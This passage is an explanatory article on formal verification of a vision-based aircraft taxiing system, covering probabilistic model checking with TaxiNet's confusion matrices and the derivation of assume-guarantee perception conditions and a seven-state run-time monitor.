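# Ravi Mangal and Corina Păsăreanu on verifying autonomous systems that steer by camera

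## The problem and the aircraft taxiing system

An autonomous vehicle that steers by camera uses a neural network to estimate its position from each image, and ordinary control software then steers using that estimate. Formal verification uses proof or exhaustive computation to show that a system cannot reach a dangerous state. It works well for control software, poorly for large neural networks, and hardly at all for the weather that affects the camera's images. In 2023 Ravi Mangal, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues published two methods for analysing such a vehicle despite these limits. Their test case for both is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway.

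Păsăreanu works at NASA Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University. Mangal was then a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon and is now at Colorado State University. Divya Gopinath of NASA Ames and Huafeng Yu, then at Boeing, co-wrote both papers with them. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), also co-written with three researchers from the University of York, replaces the camera and the network with measured error rates and computes the probability of an accident. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the network out and derives the conditions its outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe.

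### The closed loop

A camera on the aircraft takes a picture. A neural network, called the perception network, processes the picture and outputs an estimated state, which consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller uses the estimated state to choose a steering command. The aircraft then moves to a new actual state, where the camera takes the next picture. This is a closed-loop system, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. Lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control in road cars have much the same structure.

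Developers usually judge a perception network by running it on labelled images and counting the errors. This measures the network one image at a time, but the control loop runs it many times in a row. If a network gets one image in a hundred wrong, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong estimate over a hundred images is 63%. Whether a wrong estimate does any harm depends on where the aircraft is, what command the controller derives from the estimate, and whether the next estimate is right. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a shadow that causes a wrong estimate in one frame is normally still there in the next.

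Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, measured the effect on an earlier version of the same Boeing system. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the weather, the time of day and the starting position, which was up to 8 m off the line and 30° askew. In 45% of the runs the aircraft failed to get within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stay there, and in 9.1% it left the runway. The causes they found included dim early-morning light, an intersection with another runway, and the aircraft's own shadow on clear afternoons. When they reran the failing cases with the true position in place of the network's estimate, all of them passed, so the controller was not at fault. After retraining, the best version left the runway in 0.5% of runs. Simulation is good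 at finding failures and tracing them to a component, but no number of successful runs proves that the next one will succeed.

### TaxiNet and its two limits

Boeing's perception network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers, five of them convolutional (layers that scan an image for local patterns), and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. It outputs the cross-track error (cte), the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error (he), the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line in degrees. Boeing gave the researchers 11,108 labelled images, which they treated as representative of what the aircraft meets in operation. On these images, the estimates are off by an average of 1.185 m for cte and 7.86° for he.

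Boeing also supplied the two safety properties:

- The aircraft never leaves the taxiway: |cte| ≤ 8 m.
- The aircraft never turns too far from the line: |he| ≤ 35°, because beyond that angle it would be hard to manoeuvre back.

For the reasons above, the average errors are weak evidence that the system is safe, even though they are small compared with the limits of 8 m and 35°. The system also normalises TaxiNet's outputs so that they always fall inside these limits, which means TaxiNet's output cannot show when the aircraft has left the taxiway.

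### A model small enough to search

Both methods rely on model checking, which exhaustively analyzes a finite model of a system to determine whether, or with what probability, it reaches a bad state. A model checker covers every run the model allows, whereas a simulation follows one run at a time. Because the model must be finite and position and heading are continuous, the researchers divided each into a few classes and treated TaxiNet as a classifier that outputs one class for each.

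Both papers divide heading into three classes: 0 for roughly straight (−11.67° to 11.66°), 1 for pointing left and 2 for pointing right. However, they number the cte classes differently.

| Position of the aircraft | Class in the probabilistic analysis | Class in the assumption method |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 (−8.0 to −4.8 m) | 0 (−8 to −2.7 m) |
| Left | 1 (−4.8 to −1.6 m) | |
| Centre | 0 (−1.6 to 1.6 m) | 1 (−2.7 to 2.7 m) |
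| Right | 2 (1.6 to 4.8 m) | |
| Far right | 4 (4.8 to 8.0 m) | 2 (2.7 to 8 m) |

Class 0 for cte means the centre of the taxiway in one paper and the left side in the other. The three-class version is the coarsest that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried for the assumption method, and the only one they print in full.

The coarse classes make the model easy to search, but TaxiNet's errors can still put its estimate in the wrong class. In the five-class version, each cte class is 3.2 m wide and each heading class is about 23° wide. From a random point inside a class, an error of average size moves the estimate into the neighbouring class roughly a third of the time.

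The controller has three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. With three position classes it works as follows.

| Estimated position | Pointing left | Straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of the line | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The dynamics, the model of how the aircraft responds to commands, are deterministic, so the same command in the same actual state always has the same result. A turn shifts the heading by one class. The aircraft then moves one position class towards the side it now points to, or keeps its position class if it now points straight. Turning left when already pointing left breaks the 35° limit, and moving left from the left-hand class breaks the 8 m limit.

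Under these rules, accuracy and safety are only loosely related. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. TaxiNet outputs "centre, pointing left", so the controller turns right, and the aircraft is now on the right-hand side, pointing right. If the next three estimates are correct, it returns to the line. If the next estimate is instead "centre, straight", the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after only two wrong estimates in a row. But if TaxiNet's output at the same starting point is "left of the line, pointing right", both values are wrong, yet the command is still to go straight and the aircraft stays on the line.

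With perfect perception, where every estimated state equals the actual one, the model checker finds no path to either error. This is almost trivial for the model's starting state, since an aircraft that is on the line and pointing along it keeps going straight. But the rules also bring the aircraft back from each of the other eight combinations of position and heading in at most three steps. Any error in the model therefore comes from the camera and the network, which agrees with what Fremont and colleagues found in simulation.

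The simplifications call for some caution, because a result from either method is primarily a result about the simplified aircraft. The researchers built the controller and the dynamics themselves as small discrete models and left out the aircraft's speed. In the system that Fremont and colleagues simulated, the controller computed a steering angle, which is much finer than a choice among three commands. For the probabilistic analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues left continuous models to future work.

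### Why a direct check of the whole loop fails

Modelling all four components, including the camera and the network, and searching every possibility is infeasible because the network has too many possible inputs. A 360 × 200 colour image consists of 216,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which gives 256 to the power of 216,000 possible images. Nearly all of them are noise, but nobody can precisely define the set of images that a camera could take from, say, two metres left of the line, because sunlight, rain, tyre marks and camera faults also change the image. A proof needs such a definition to state exactly what it covers.

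The neural network is another difficulty. When Păsăreanu and colleagues introduced the assumption method in 2023, they wrote that verification tools for neural networks scaled only to modest-sized networks and gave only partial guarantees, which did not cover the whole input space. The tools can now handle larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The largest network in that track had 138 million parameters. Size alone would probably not stop such a tool on a network like TaxiNet today.

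These guarantees are still partial. A typical image problem in the competition starts from one picture, lets the pixels change slightly (by 1/255 of their range in one of the benchmarks), and requires a proof that the network's answer stays the same. The proof covers only images very close to that picture, so it does not cover the same stretch of taxiway an hour later with a shadow across it. Even with a much broader guarantee about the network, somebody would still have to show that the network keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

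In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) survey several ways researchers have tried to get around the missing model of the images. One approach is to model the camera geometrically. Given a three-dimensional scene made of triangles and the equations of a pinhole camera, a program can compute exactly which image the camera takes from each position. In one such study, the check took about an hour for synthetic roads with up to 800 triangle edges. A later refinement scales considerably better, but the result still applies to the modelled scene, not to the light on a real taxiway.

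Other groups train a second neural network to generate plausible images from a position and a few extra numbers that represent the surroundings. Joining this generator to the network under test gives a combined network with only a few inputs, which ordinary verifiers can handle. Researchers have applied the idea to aircraft taxiing, and their work is the source of one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. It combines a generator and a taxiing controller in a single network with four inputs, two for the state of the aircraft and two for the environment. The guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce, so if it never produces a runway intersection, the proof does not cover intersections. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore compares its image model with held-out images, for taxiing and for emergency braking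 in cars, and treats only the braking case as still open.

Perception contracts are the approach most similar to the two methods of 2023. A contract is a relation between a vehicle's actual and estimated states. It might require the estimate to be within half a metre of the truth, but it can also be far more irregular. Researchers prove that the vehicle is safe with any network that satisfies the contract, then use data to test how well the real network satisfies it. This second step is empirical because the contract refers to the true position from which an image was taken, and that information is not available to a network verifier.

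### Cutting the loop in two

Păsăreanu had been working towards a division of this kind for some years. In the white paper *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed verifying a system in parts, each with a contract that states what the part guarantees and under which conditions. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The braking system and the vehicle form one part, whose contract is that the car stops in time whenever the network outputs "red". To obtain a contract for the other part, the network, they grouped known inputs into clusters and used a verifier to prove that every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre gets the same label.

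In theory, the proposal works if the two contracts together imply that the car is safe. The white paper states this condition but does not show that the car meets it. A picture of a red light that falls outside every verified region has no guarantee, and the procedure does not choose regions based on what the brakes need. The 177 regions with reported proofs are also from a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks take five numbers as input rather than images. Mitra and colleagues write that the contract on the network is sure to hold but may still be too weak to make the system safe.

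In 2023 the group divided the control loop in a slightly different place and started from the other end. The controller and the dynamics form one half, which is small, fully known and easy to model-check. The camera is now grouped with the network in the other half, so no image crosses the boundary. The lens, the light and all 24 network layers can then be treated as a single map from the aircraft's actual state to TaxiNet's estimate of it. The probabilistic analysis describes this map using measured frequencies, while the assumption method leaves it unspecified and works out which sequences of estimates would be safe.

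## Computing the probability of an accident from the network's error rates

The measured frequencies come from Boeing's labelled images, on which Păsăreanu and colleagues counted how often TaxiNet puts the aircraft in the wrong class. One actual state s can produce many different images, so the perception network p may give different estimated states s_est for it. The probabilistic abstraction α gives the probability of each:

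α(s, s_est) = the probability that p(image) = s_est, for an image taken in state s

### From error counts to probabilities

The researchers estimate α from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Each entry counts the images of that true class that got that answer. Dividing an entry by its row total gives the estimated probability. For heading, TaxiNet's counts and the resulting probabilities are:

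| True heading | Read as straight | Read as pointing left | Read as pointing right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Pointing left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Pointing right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

TaxiNet gets the heading class right for 70% of the images overall, but it recognises a left-pointing aircraft 96% of the time and a right-pointing one only about half the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes this difference. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference or the direction of the errors, which determines the command the controller gives.

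Building α requires the network's outputs but not its weights, and the size of the table does not depend on the size of the network. For this system, a 3 × 3 table for heading and a 5 × 5 table for position replace the camera and the 24-layer network. Using separate tables is a simplification because the model then draws the two errors independently, although a shadow that spoils the position estimate may well spoil the heading estimate too. The researchers note that a joint table would be more precise, but it would have 225 entries, so the 11,108 images would provide about 49 per entry on average.

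The idea comes from DeepDECS, a method that Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues used in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022) to design controllers rather than analyse existing ones. DeepDECS put confusion matrices into a Markov model, with separate matrices for inputs that pass a check on the network and inputs that fail it, but it did not compute confidence intervals.

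### Two steps by hand

Together, α, the controller and the dynamics form a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a finite model that moves between states in steps with fixed probabilities. The first two steps are simple enough to work out by hand. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it uses the counts from Păsăreanu and colleagues' appendix.

The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. From there TaxiNet reads the position as centre with probability 0.842, as right of the line with probability 0.148 and as left of it with probability 0.010. Combining these with the first row of the heading table gives the probability of each command:

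| Command | Estimates that lead to it | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | centre and straight; right and pointing left; left and pointing right | 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 | 0.614 |
| Turn right | centre and pointing left; left and either straight or pointing left | 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) | 0.266 |
| Turn left | centre and pointing right; right and either straight or pointing right | 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) | 0.121 |

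When the aircraft is exactly where it should be, the controller still gives an unnecessary turn command nearly 39% of the time. This rate would be slightly higher if some errors did not cancel. In 4.5% of cases, TaxiNet makes two errors, placing the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing left, and the controller correctly goes straight.

None of these commands causes an accident in the first step. After an unnecessary right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, and a second right turn would take it past the 35° limit. That second turn normally happens only if TaxiNet misclassifies the heading as pointing left, which has probability 0.107, and the position as centre. The first turn and the heading error together have a probability of 0.266 × 0.107, or 2.8%. Including the position error lowers this to about 1%, which is the probability of a heading violation at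 the second step.

The mirror-image accident is far less likely. After an unnecessary left turn the aircraft points left, and TaxiNet almost always recognises that heading, so the controller almost always steers back. Most of the early risk therefore comes from TaxiNet's difficulty in recognising right-pointing headings. Collecting more images of those headings before retraining would be an obvious step.

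Leaving the taxiway takes longer. With five position classes, an aircraft at the centre needs at least three moves to cross the edge, because it has to pass through the right and far-right classes (or their counterparts on the left) first.

### Longer runs

For longer runs the researchers used PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. They wrote the first safety property as P=?[F (cte = −1)]. Here −1 labels a position off the taxiway, F means "eventually", and P=? denotes the probability to be computed. The heading property has the same form.

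Over 29 moves there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences of estimates, far too many to go through one by one. But in a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the aircraft's current position and heading, not on the route it took to get there. PRISM can therefore calculate the probability of each combination of position and heading from the probabilities at the previous step, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On a laptop, Păsăreanu and colleagues got an answer for a horizon of N = 30 in less than 0.1 seconds.

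The result depends heavily on the time horizon, because an accident is possible from every state in this model and, with no time limit, would eventually happen with probability 1. The researchers justify a short horizon by noting that a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway, so the system only has to steer from one to the next. But the model leaves out speed, so a step doesn't cover a fixed distance, and it is hard to say how many steps a real stretch between waypoints would take. A full taxi route also has many such stretches, so its total risk is higher than the risk of any one of them.

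### Rejecting images that the network probably misreads

The second model in the paper adds a run-time guard, which checks how the network processes each image and rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. Ready-made checks did not suit TaxiNet, partly because it outputs numbers rather than classes and partly because the researchers did not have its training data. They instead used rules about the values of the network's neurons.

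The rules come from Prophecy, a technique that Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Prophecy runs the network on many images, records the neuron values in one or more inner layers, and labels each image by whether the output was acceptable. It then trains a decision tree to predict the label from the neuron values. Each path through the tree is a series of comparisons, and it becomes a rule if all the images that reach its end have the same label.

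For TaxiNet, an output counts as invalid if the position is off by more than 1 m or the heading by more than 5°. One of the published rules combines eight comparisons on seven neurons in the last layers before the output. For example, neuron 85 in the first of these layers must be at most −0.998, and neuron 50 in the second must be at most 3.31. If all eight comparisons hold, the guard rejects the image. The network computes these values anyway, so the check adds little computation.

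Prophecy can sometimes prove its rules. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe a rule for recognising the handwritten digit 5 that a solver proved in 15 seconds for a bounded region of inputs. No solver could prove TaxiNet's rules, because they predict a distance from the true position, which is not part of the network. TaxiNet's rules are statistical predictions, and rules that predict mistakes can do much worse on new data. One rule for misread digits was right every time on the training images, but on test images it was right 80% of the time and caught 30% of the mistakes. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, the precision of a similar rule dropped from 100% to 36%.

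When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After M rejections in a row it aborts and hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass, or 82.1%, and the researchers recomputed both confusion matrices from these images alone:

| | All images | Images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position class | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading class | 69.99% | 76% |

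These figures imply that TaxiNet had the right position class for about 47% of the rejected images and the right heading class for a little over 40%. So the guard picks out images that are harder than average, but it also rejects many correct estimates and still lets through a wrong position class for about one image in three.

Even so, PRISM computed lower probabilities for both kinds of accident with the guard than without it. Some of this drop comes from aborted runs, which cannot end in an accident, but Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the probability of aborting is very small, so most of the improvement must come from better estimates.

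The model probably makes aborting look rarer than it would be. In the model, each image has a 0.179 probability of being rejected, regardless of whether the previous one was. Three rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179³, about 0.6%, and five in a row about 0.02%. On a real taxiway, successive images are much alike, so an image taken just after a rejected one is likely to be rejected too. The model also keeps the aircraft in place while the camera tries again. It uses the same rejection rate in every state, although the researchers point out that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

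### How far to trust the numbers

All these probabilities are estimates from a finite number of images. The 0.107 in the hand calculation comes from 211 of 1,972 images, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.093 to 0.121. Even this interval assumes that the images are independent and representative of what the aircraft will meet. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015) warn in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* that a Markov model compounds estimation errors in ways that are hard to predict, because its result is a nonlinear function of the probabilities.

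Their answer is FACT, which calculates a confidence interval for the final result. Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, illustrate it with a software service that completed 3,747 requests and timed out on 125. After a time-out, the service tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. FACT works in three main steps:

1. It leaves the unknown probabilities as symbols and derives a formula for the result. If x is the probability of a time-out, the probability that a request ultimately fails is 9x / (10 − x).
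2. It uses the counts to compute a confidence interval for each unknown probability. When a model has several independent sets of counts, each one needs a stricter level. TaxiNet's two tables have eight rows between them, so an overall level of 95% requires about 99.4% for each row.
3. It searches these intervals for the smallest and largest values that the formula can take.

In the example, the observed time-out rate of 3.2% gives a failure probability of 2.9%, but an ordinary 95% interval for x allows failure probabilities of up to 3.4%. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether the service would meet a requirement of "at most 3%", although the point estimate is below that limit. Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson found that point estimates were misleading in this way in many of their own scenarios.

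For the taxiing aircraft, the first step took too much computation. When PRISM works with symbols instead of numbers, it has to store a formula for each state rather than a single probability, and the formula gets longer with every move as new combinations of errors become possible. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not get beyond N = 4 within two hours. Fang, Calinescu and colleagues had developed a faster technique for deriving such formulas in *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022), but Păsăreanu's team found it not yet mature enough for their models.

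With a horizon of N = 4, the aircraft makes three moves, the minimum needed to leave the taxiway from the centre. The interval for that accident therefore covers only runs in which the aircraft moves outwards at every step, and excludes those in which it drifts, partly recovers and drifts again. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the published intervals stay below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for a heading violation, and they are narrower with the guard. The PRISM results for longer horizons have no intervals.

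### Errors that never appeared in the data

Of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft points left, TaxiNet classified none as pointing right, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The data do not establish that the rate is zero. At 95% confidence, they rule out only rates above 0.14%, because an error with that rate would have a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,101 independent images.

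The confidence analysis does not allow for this, because the researchers computed the intervals as if every transition they had not observed had zero probability. This makes little difference in the first two steps. Even at a rate of 0.14%, this error would add at most 0.121 × 0.0014, or about 0.02 percentage points, to a risk of about 1%. But if the system had to meet a target of one accident in a million, the added risk could be about 170 times the whole allowance. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a talk about this work, Păsăreanu suggested "smarter" sampling for rare events, such as stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups of situations so that the uncommon ones are not missed.

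Păsăreanu and colleagues also conclude from the zeros in the position table that TaxiNet does not make "blatant" errors, such as placing an aircraft on the right of the line when it is on the left, and they say formal proofs could guarantee that such errors never happen. But their appendix table includes four images taken from the left that TaxiNet read as right, and four from the right that it read as left. These eight images out of 11,108 barely affect the computed probabilities, which already take them into account, but they are counterexamples, so it is impossible to prove that TaxiNet never confuses the two sides. The remark does not cover heading, where the same kind of confusion is common in one direction. TaxiNet read 211 right-pointing images as pointing left, and this error accounts for most of the 1% risk at the second step.

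## Deriving what the network must get right

The second method needs no images or error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume the network can give any answer in any situation, even if it reports the aircraft on the wrong side of the taxiway every time, and work out which sequences of answers would still keep the aircraft safe. The method therefore accounts for errors that never appeared in Boeing's data. It also accounts for fog, a dirty lens or a deliberate attack on the network, because these can affect the aircraft only through the network's output, and the analysis already allows every output.

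The result is an explicit condition on perception, which is unusual. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees* (2025), a survey of guarantees for software-controlled physical systems, reports that assumptions about perception accompany safety guarantees less often than they accompany results on feasibility or performance.

### The rule and the weakest assumption

The method uses assume-guarantee reasoning, a way of verifying a system in parts. Call the controller and the dynamics M₁, the camera and the network M₂, and the safety property P. The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. The rule is:

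If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

If the controller and the dynamics are safe whenever A holds, and the camera and the network always make A hold, then the two halves running together (M₁ ‖ M₂) are safe without any further condition.

Finding some A for the first premise is easy, since an assumption that forbids every estimate would do. The useful one is the weakest assumption A_w, the least restrictive condition that still keeps M₁ safe. Its definition is that for every possible component N:

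M₁ ‖ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A_w.

The "if" makes the assumption sufficient for safety. The "only if" means that it forbids nothing harmless.

The concept and most of the algorithm come from *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), by Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, which deals with ordinary software. They tried the method on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. From a property and a 524-state model of one module, they derived a seven-state assumption that the rest of the software must take a lock before reading a certain shared variable and hold the lock until it has cleared the variable. The module that had to obey this rule was also software with a known design, so they could check it, and it passed. The aircraft's camera and network have no such model, so nobody can prove the second premise in the same way.

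### Computing the assumption

The algorithm works on labelled transition systems (LTSs), which are finite models whose moves have names but no probabilities. M₁ and M₂ share two kinds of moves, which alternate. M₁ receives estimates and produces updates of the actual state. The commands are internal to M₁.

1. Combine M₁ with an error model of the property, which enters an error state as soon as the aircraft breaks a limit. Hide all moves that are not part of the chosen interface, such as the commands.
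2. Propagate the error backwards. If M₁ can get from some state to the error state without receiving another estimate, that state becomes an error state too.
3. Make the model deterministic, so that each sequence of visible moves leads to one state. Where a sequence could lead to several states of the old model, the new state is the set of all of them. If the set contains the error state, the whole set counts as an error, because the sequence does not guarantee safety.
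4. Complete the model. Some moves can never happen in some states. For example, an aircraft that has just turned right cannot be pointing left. Send these missing moves to an extra "sink" state where everything is allowed, since there is no need to restrict what never happens.
5. Delete the error state and all moves into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

In an example of the second step, the aircraft is on the right, pointing right, but the network outputs "centre, straight". The controller steers the aircraft straight ahead, and it crosses the edge. Neither the network nor the camera could do anything more after the network gave its estimate, so the estimate has to count as the error.

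The 2002 algorithm propagated errors only over hidden moves. The 2023 version also propagates them over updates of the actual state, because the camera and the network can read these updates but cannot influence them. Without this change, an assumption could "prevent" an accident by omitting the read of the update that puts the aircraft off the taxiway. The change makes no difference in the taxiing model, because an error there directly follows a hidden command. An earlier draft by Păsăreanu and colleagues lacked the extra rule and reported the same result.

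Theorem 2 in the paper states that the algorithm produces the weakest assumption when the interface includes both estimates and actual states. Therefore, if a network breaks the assumption, the model contains at least one run in which that network takes the aircraft off the taxiway or past the 35° limit.

### The seven-state monitor

The aircraft needs the camera because it does not know its actual state, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed another assumption over the network's estimates alone. They used it as a run-time monitor, a program that follows the sequence of network outputs and stops the system when the sequence violates the assumption. With three position classes, the monitor has seven states.

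It treats estimates that trigger the same command as equivalent, so the nine possible estimates form three groups of three, one for each command.

The published diagram numbers the monitor's states, but the table below labels them by the aircraft's actual state, as derived from the dynamics code.

| Actual state | Estimate triggers "go straight" | Estimate triggers "turn left" | Estimate triggers "turn right" |
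|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight (start) | centre, straight | left, pointing left | right, pointing right |
| Right, pointing right | stop | right, straight | stop |
| Right, straight | right, straight | centre, pointing left | stop |
| Centre, pointing left | left, pointing left | stop | centre, straight |
| Left, pointing left | stop | stop | left, straight |
| Left, straight | left, straight | stop | centre, pointing right |
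| Centre, pointing right | right, pointing right | centre, straight | stop |

If the network's first output is "centre, pointing left", the controller turns right and the monitor moves to the second row. Only a left turn is safe there, because going straight would cross the edge and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. The monitor accepts the three estimates that trigger a left turn and stops the aircraft on the other six, including "centre, straight".

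If the next estimate is "right, straight", the controller turns left. The aircraft is still on the right but now points along the taxiway, and the monitor accepts six estimates. Another left turn takes the aircraft to the centre, pointing left, and a right turn then returns it to its starting state.

### Requirements for single images

A monitor needs a sequence of outputs, whereas developers mostly test and train networks on separate labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also extract local specifications, which state the acceptable estimates for one actual state. They take the model from the third step of the algorithm, with its error state still in place. For each actual state, they list the estimates that do not lead directly to the error state. For an aircraft on the right, pointing right, the result is:

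actual state = (right, pointing right) ⇒ estimated state is (right, pointing right), (right, straight) or (centre, pointing right)

The correct estimate is safe, and so are two of the eight wrong ones. The network may misjudge either the position or the heading by one class, but not both.

The error rates in the paper's appendix show how much this differs from ordinary accuracy. The following calculation is not in the paper. Like the model, it treats position and heading errors as independent.

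| Actual state | Both classes correct | Estimate is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Right, pointing right | 31% | 74% |
| Left, pointing left | 31% | 97% |

TaxiNet's accuracy is equally poor in both situations. But an unsafe estimate is nearly nine times as likely in the first, so better training would help most there.

According to Theorem 4, a camera and network that satisfy every local specification also satisfy the assumption over estimates and actual states, so the system is safe. The converse is false. A network that ignored its images and always output "centre, straight" would satisfy the assumption, because the model's aircraft starts on the line and would keep going straight. But it would violate the specification above, which applies to any image taken from the right with the aircraft pointing right, even if this network would never bring the aircraft there.

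Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest several uses for these results:

- Testers could check sequences of outputs against the assumption over estimates, which requires no labels.
- Developers could use the same assumption to train a network on unlabelled real images.
- With labelled images, they could accept any estimate that meets the local specification instead of demanding the exact class. This might produce a better network, since the training has more freedom.

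They left all three untried. They do report that Boeing was using the local specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

The first suggestion would require test images from a simulation in which the network itself steers, because the assumption presupposes that the aircraft carried out the command that each estimate triggered. In a recording of somebody else taxiing along the line, two outputs of "centre, pointing left" in a row would break the assumption, even though the second image would have come from a different place if TaxiNet had been in control.

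### Finer grids and frequent stops

To see how the method scales, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into more and more position classes while keeping the three heading classes. MaxCTE is the highest position class number, so there are MaxCTE + 1 position classes. They ran the algorithm on a MacBook Air.

| MaxCTE | Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
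|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 15 | 261 | 13 | 0.126 |
| 14 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.143 |
| 50 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.919 |
| 100 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.529 |

A monitor with 301 states is still trivial to run on board, but computing it is harder. Between the last two rows, the number of classes roughly doubles, M₁ becomes four times as large and the computation takes 28 times as long. A finer heading grid would increase the time further. Giannakopoulou and colleagues had already identified the third step as the bottleneck, because in the worst case the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of states. For cases where the computation becomes too slow, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest merging estimates that lead to the same decision.

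They also used PRISM to compute the probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft, for two versions of the network. For this experiment they put the camera and the network back into the model as a table of measured error rates. They confirmed that the aircraft never breaks either safety limit when the monitor is running. As the number of steps grows, the probability of a stop tends to 1 for both versions, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

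By a hand calculation with the seven states above and the error rates in the appendix, the monitor stops the aircraft on the second image with a probability of about 8%, and within ten images with a probability of about 49%. The coarse grid is partly the cause, because a single unnecessary turn puts the aircraft in the outermost class, from which going straight crosses the edge. With five position classes, it takes at least two moves to reach the outermost class. Even so, a system that stops this often would be of little use at an airport.

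### What the monitor knows

The monitor's guarantee depends on a known starting state and deterministic dynamics, two conditions that the paper does not examine. What follows is an inference from the published code and results.

With a known start and deterministic dynamics, the past commands determine exactly where the aircraft is. Each estimate determines a command, so a program that receives only the estimates can track the true position. This is dead reckoning, which means working out a position from the starting point and the movements since. The monitor uses each estimate only to work out the controller's next command, not as evidence of where the aircraft is.

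The size of the monitor fits this explanation. There are 3 × (MaxCTE + 1) combinations of position and heading, but two of them are unreachable. An aircraft in the leftmost class cannot be pointing right, because it would have had to come from further left, and for the same reason an aircraft in the rightmost class cannot be pointing left. This leaves 3 × MaxCTE + 1 reachable safe states, which matches the monitor's size in every row of the published table.

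So the monitor stops the aircraft whenever, and only when, the next command would cause an accident in the model. The 49% above is therefore also the probability of an accident within ten images without the monitor. The monitor doesn't make the network's errors rarer, and the only way to reduce the stops is to improve the perception or the controller.

Under these conditions the camera is unnecessary, since a program that knows the exact position could steer without it. Real aircraft need cameras because their starting position is not known exactly and because wind, tyres and slopes move them in ways that no model predicts perfectly. The monitor works poorly under this uncertainty. Suppose a gust can push an aircraft that is going straight one class to the right. After one "go straight" from the centre, the aircraft may be in the centre or on the right. A second "go straight" could then take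 it over the edge, so the monitor would have to stop the aircraft, even if the network had correctly output "centre, straight" both times.

An uncertain starting state can be worse. If the aircraft might be on the right pointing right, or on the left pointing left, it must turn left in the first case and right in the second. No single estimate triggers both turns, so the monitor would reject all nine estimates and the aircraft would never move. The earlier draft's code allowed a range of starting states, but the published version always starts the aircraft at the centre, pointing straight.

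Păsăreanu and colleagues state the general principle that an assumption referring to fewer kinds of moves is at least as strict. It may be empty, which means that no condition on the estimates alone can guarantee safety. In their taxiing model, leaving out the actual states does not make the assumption stricter, because the estimates determine them. In a model with wind, it could make the assumption much stricter. They mention that other sensors might supply the actual state at run time, but those sensors would then have to be reliable too.

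### Stopping and its alternatives

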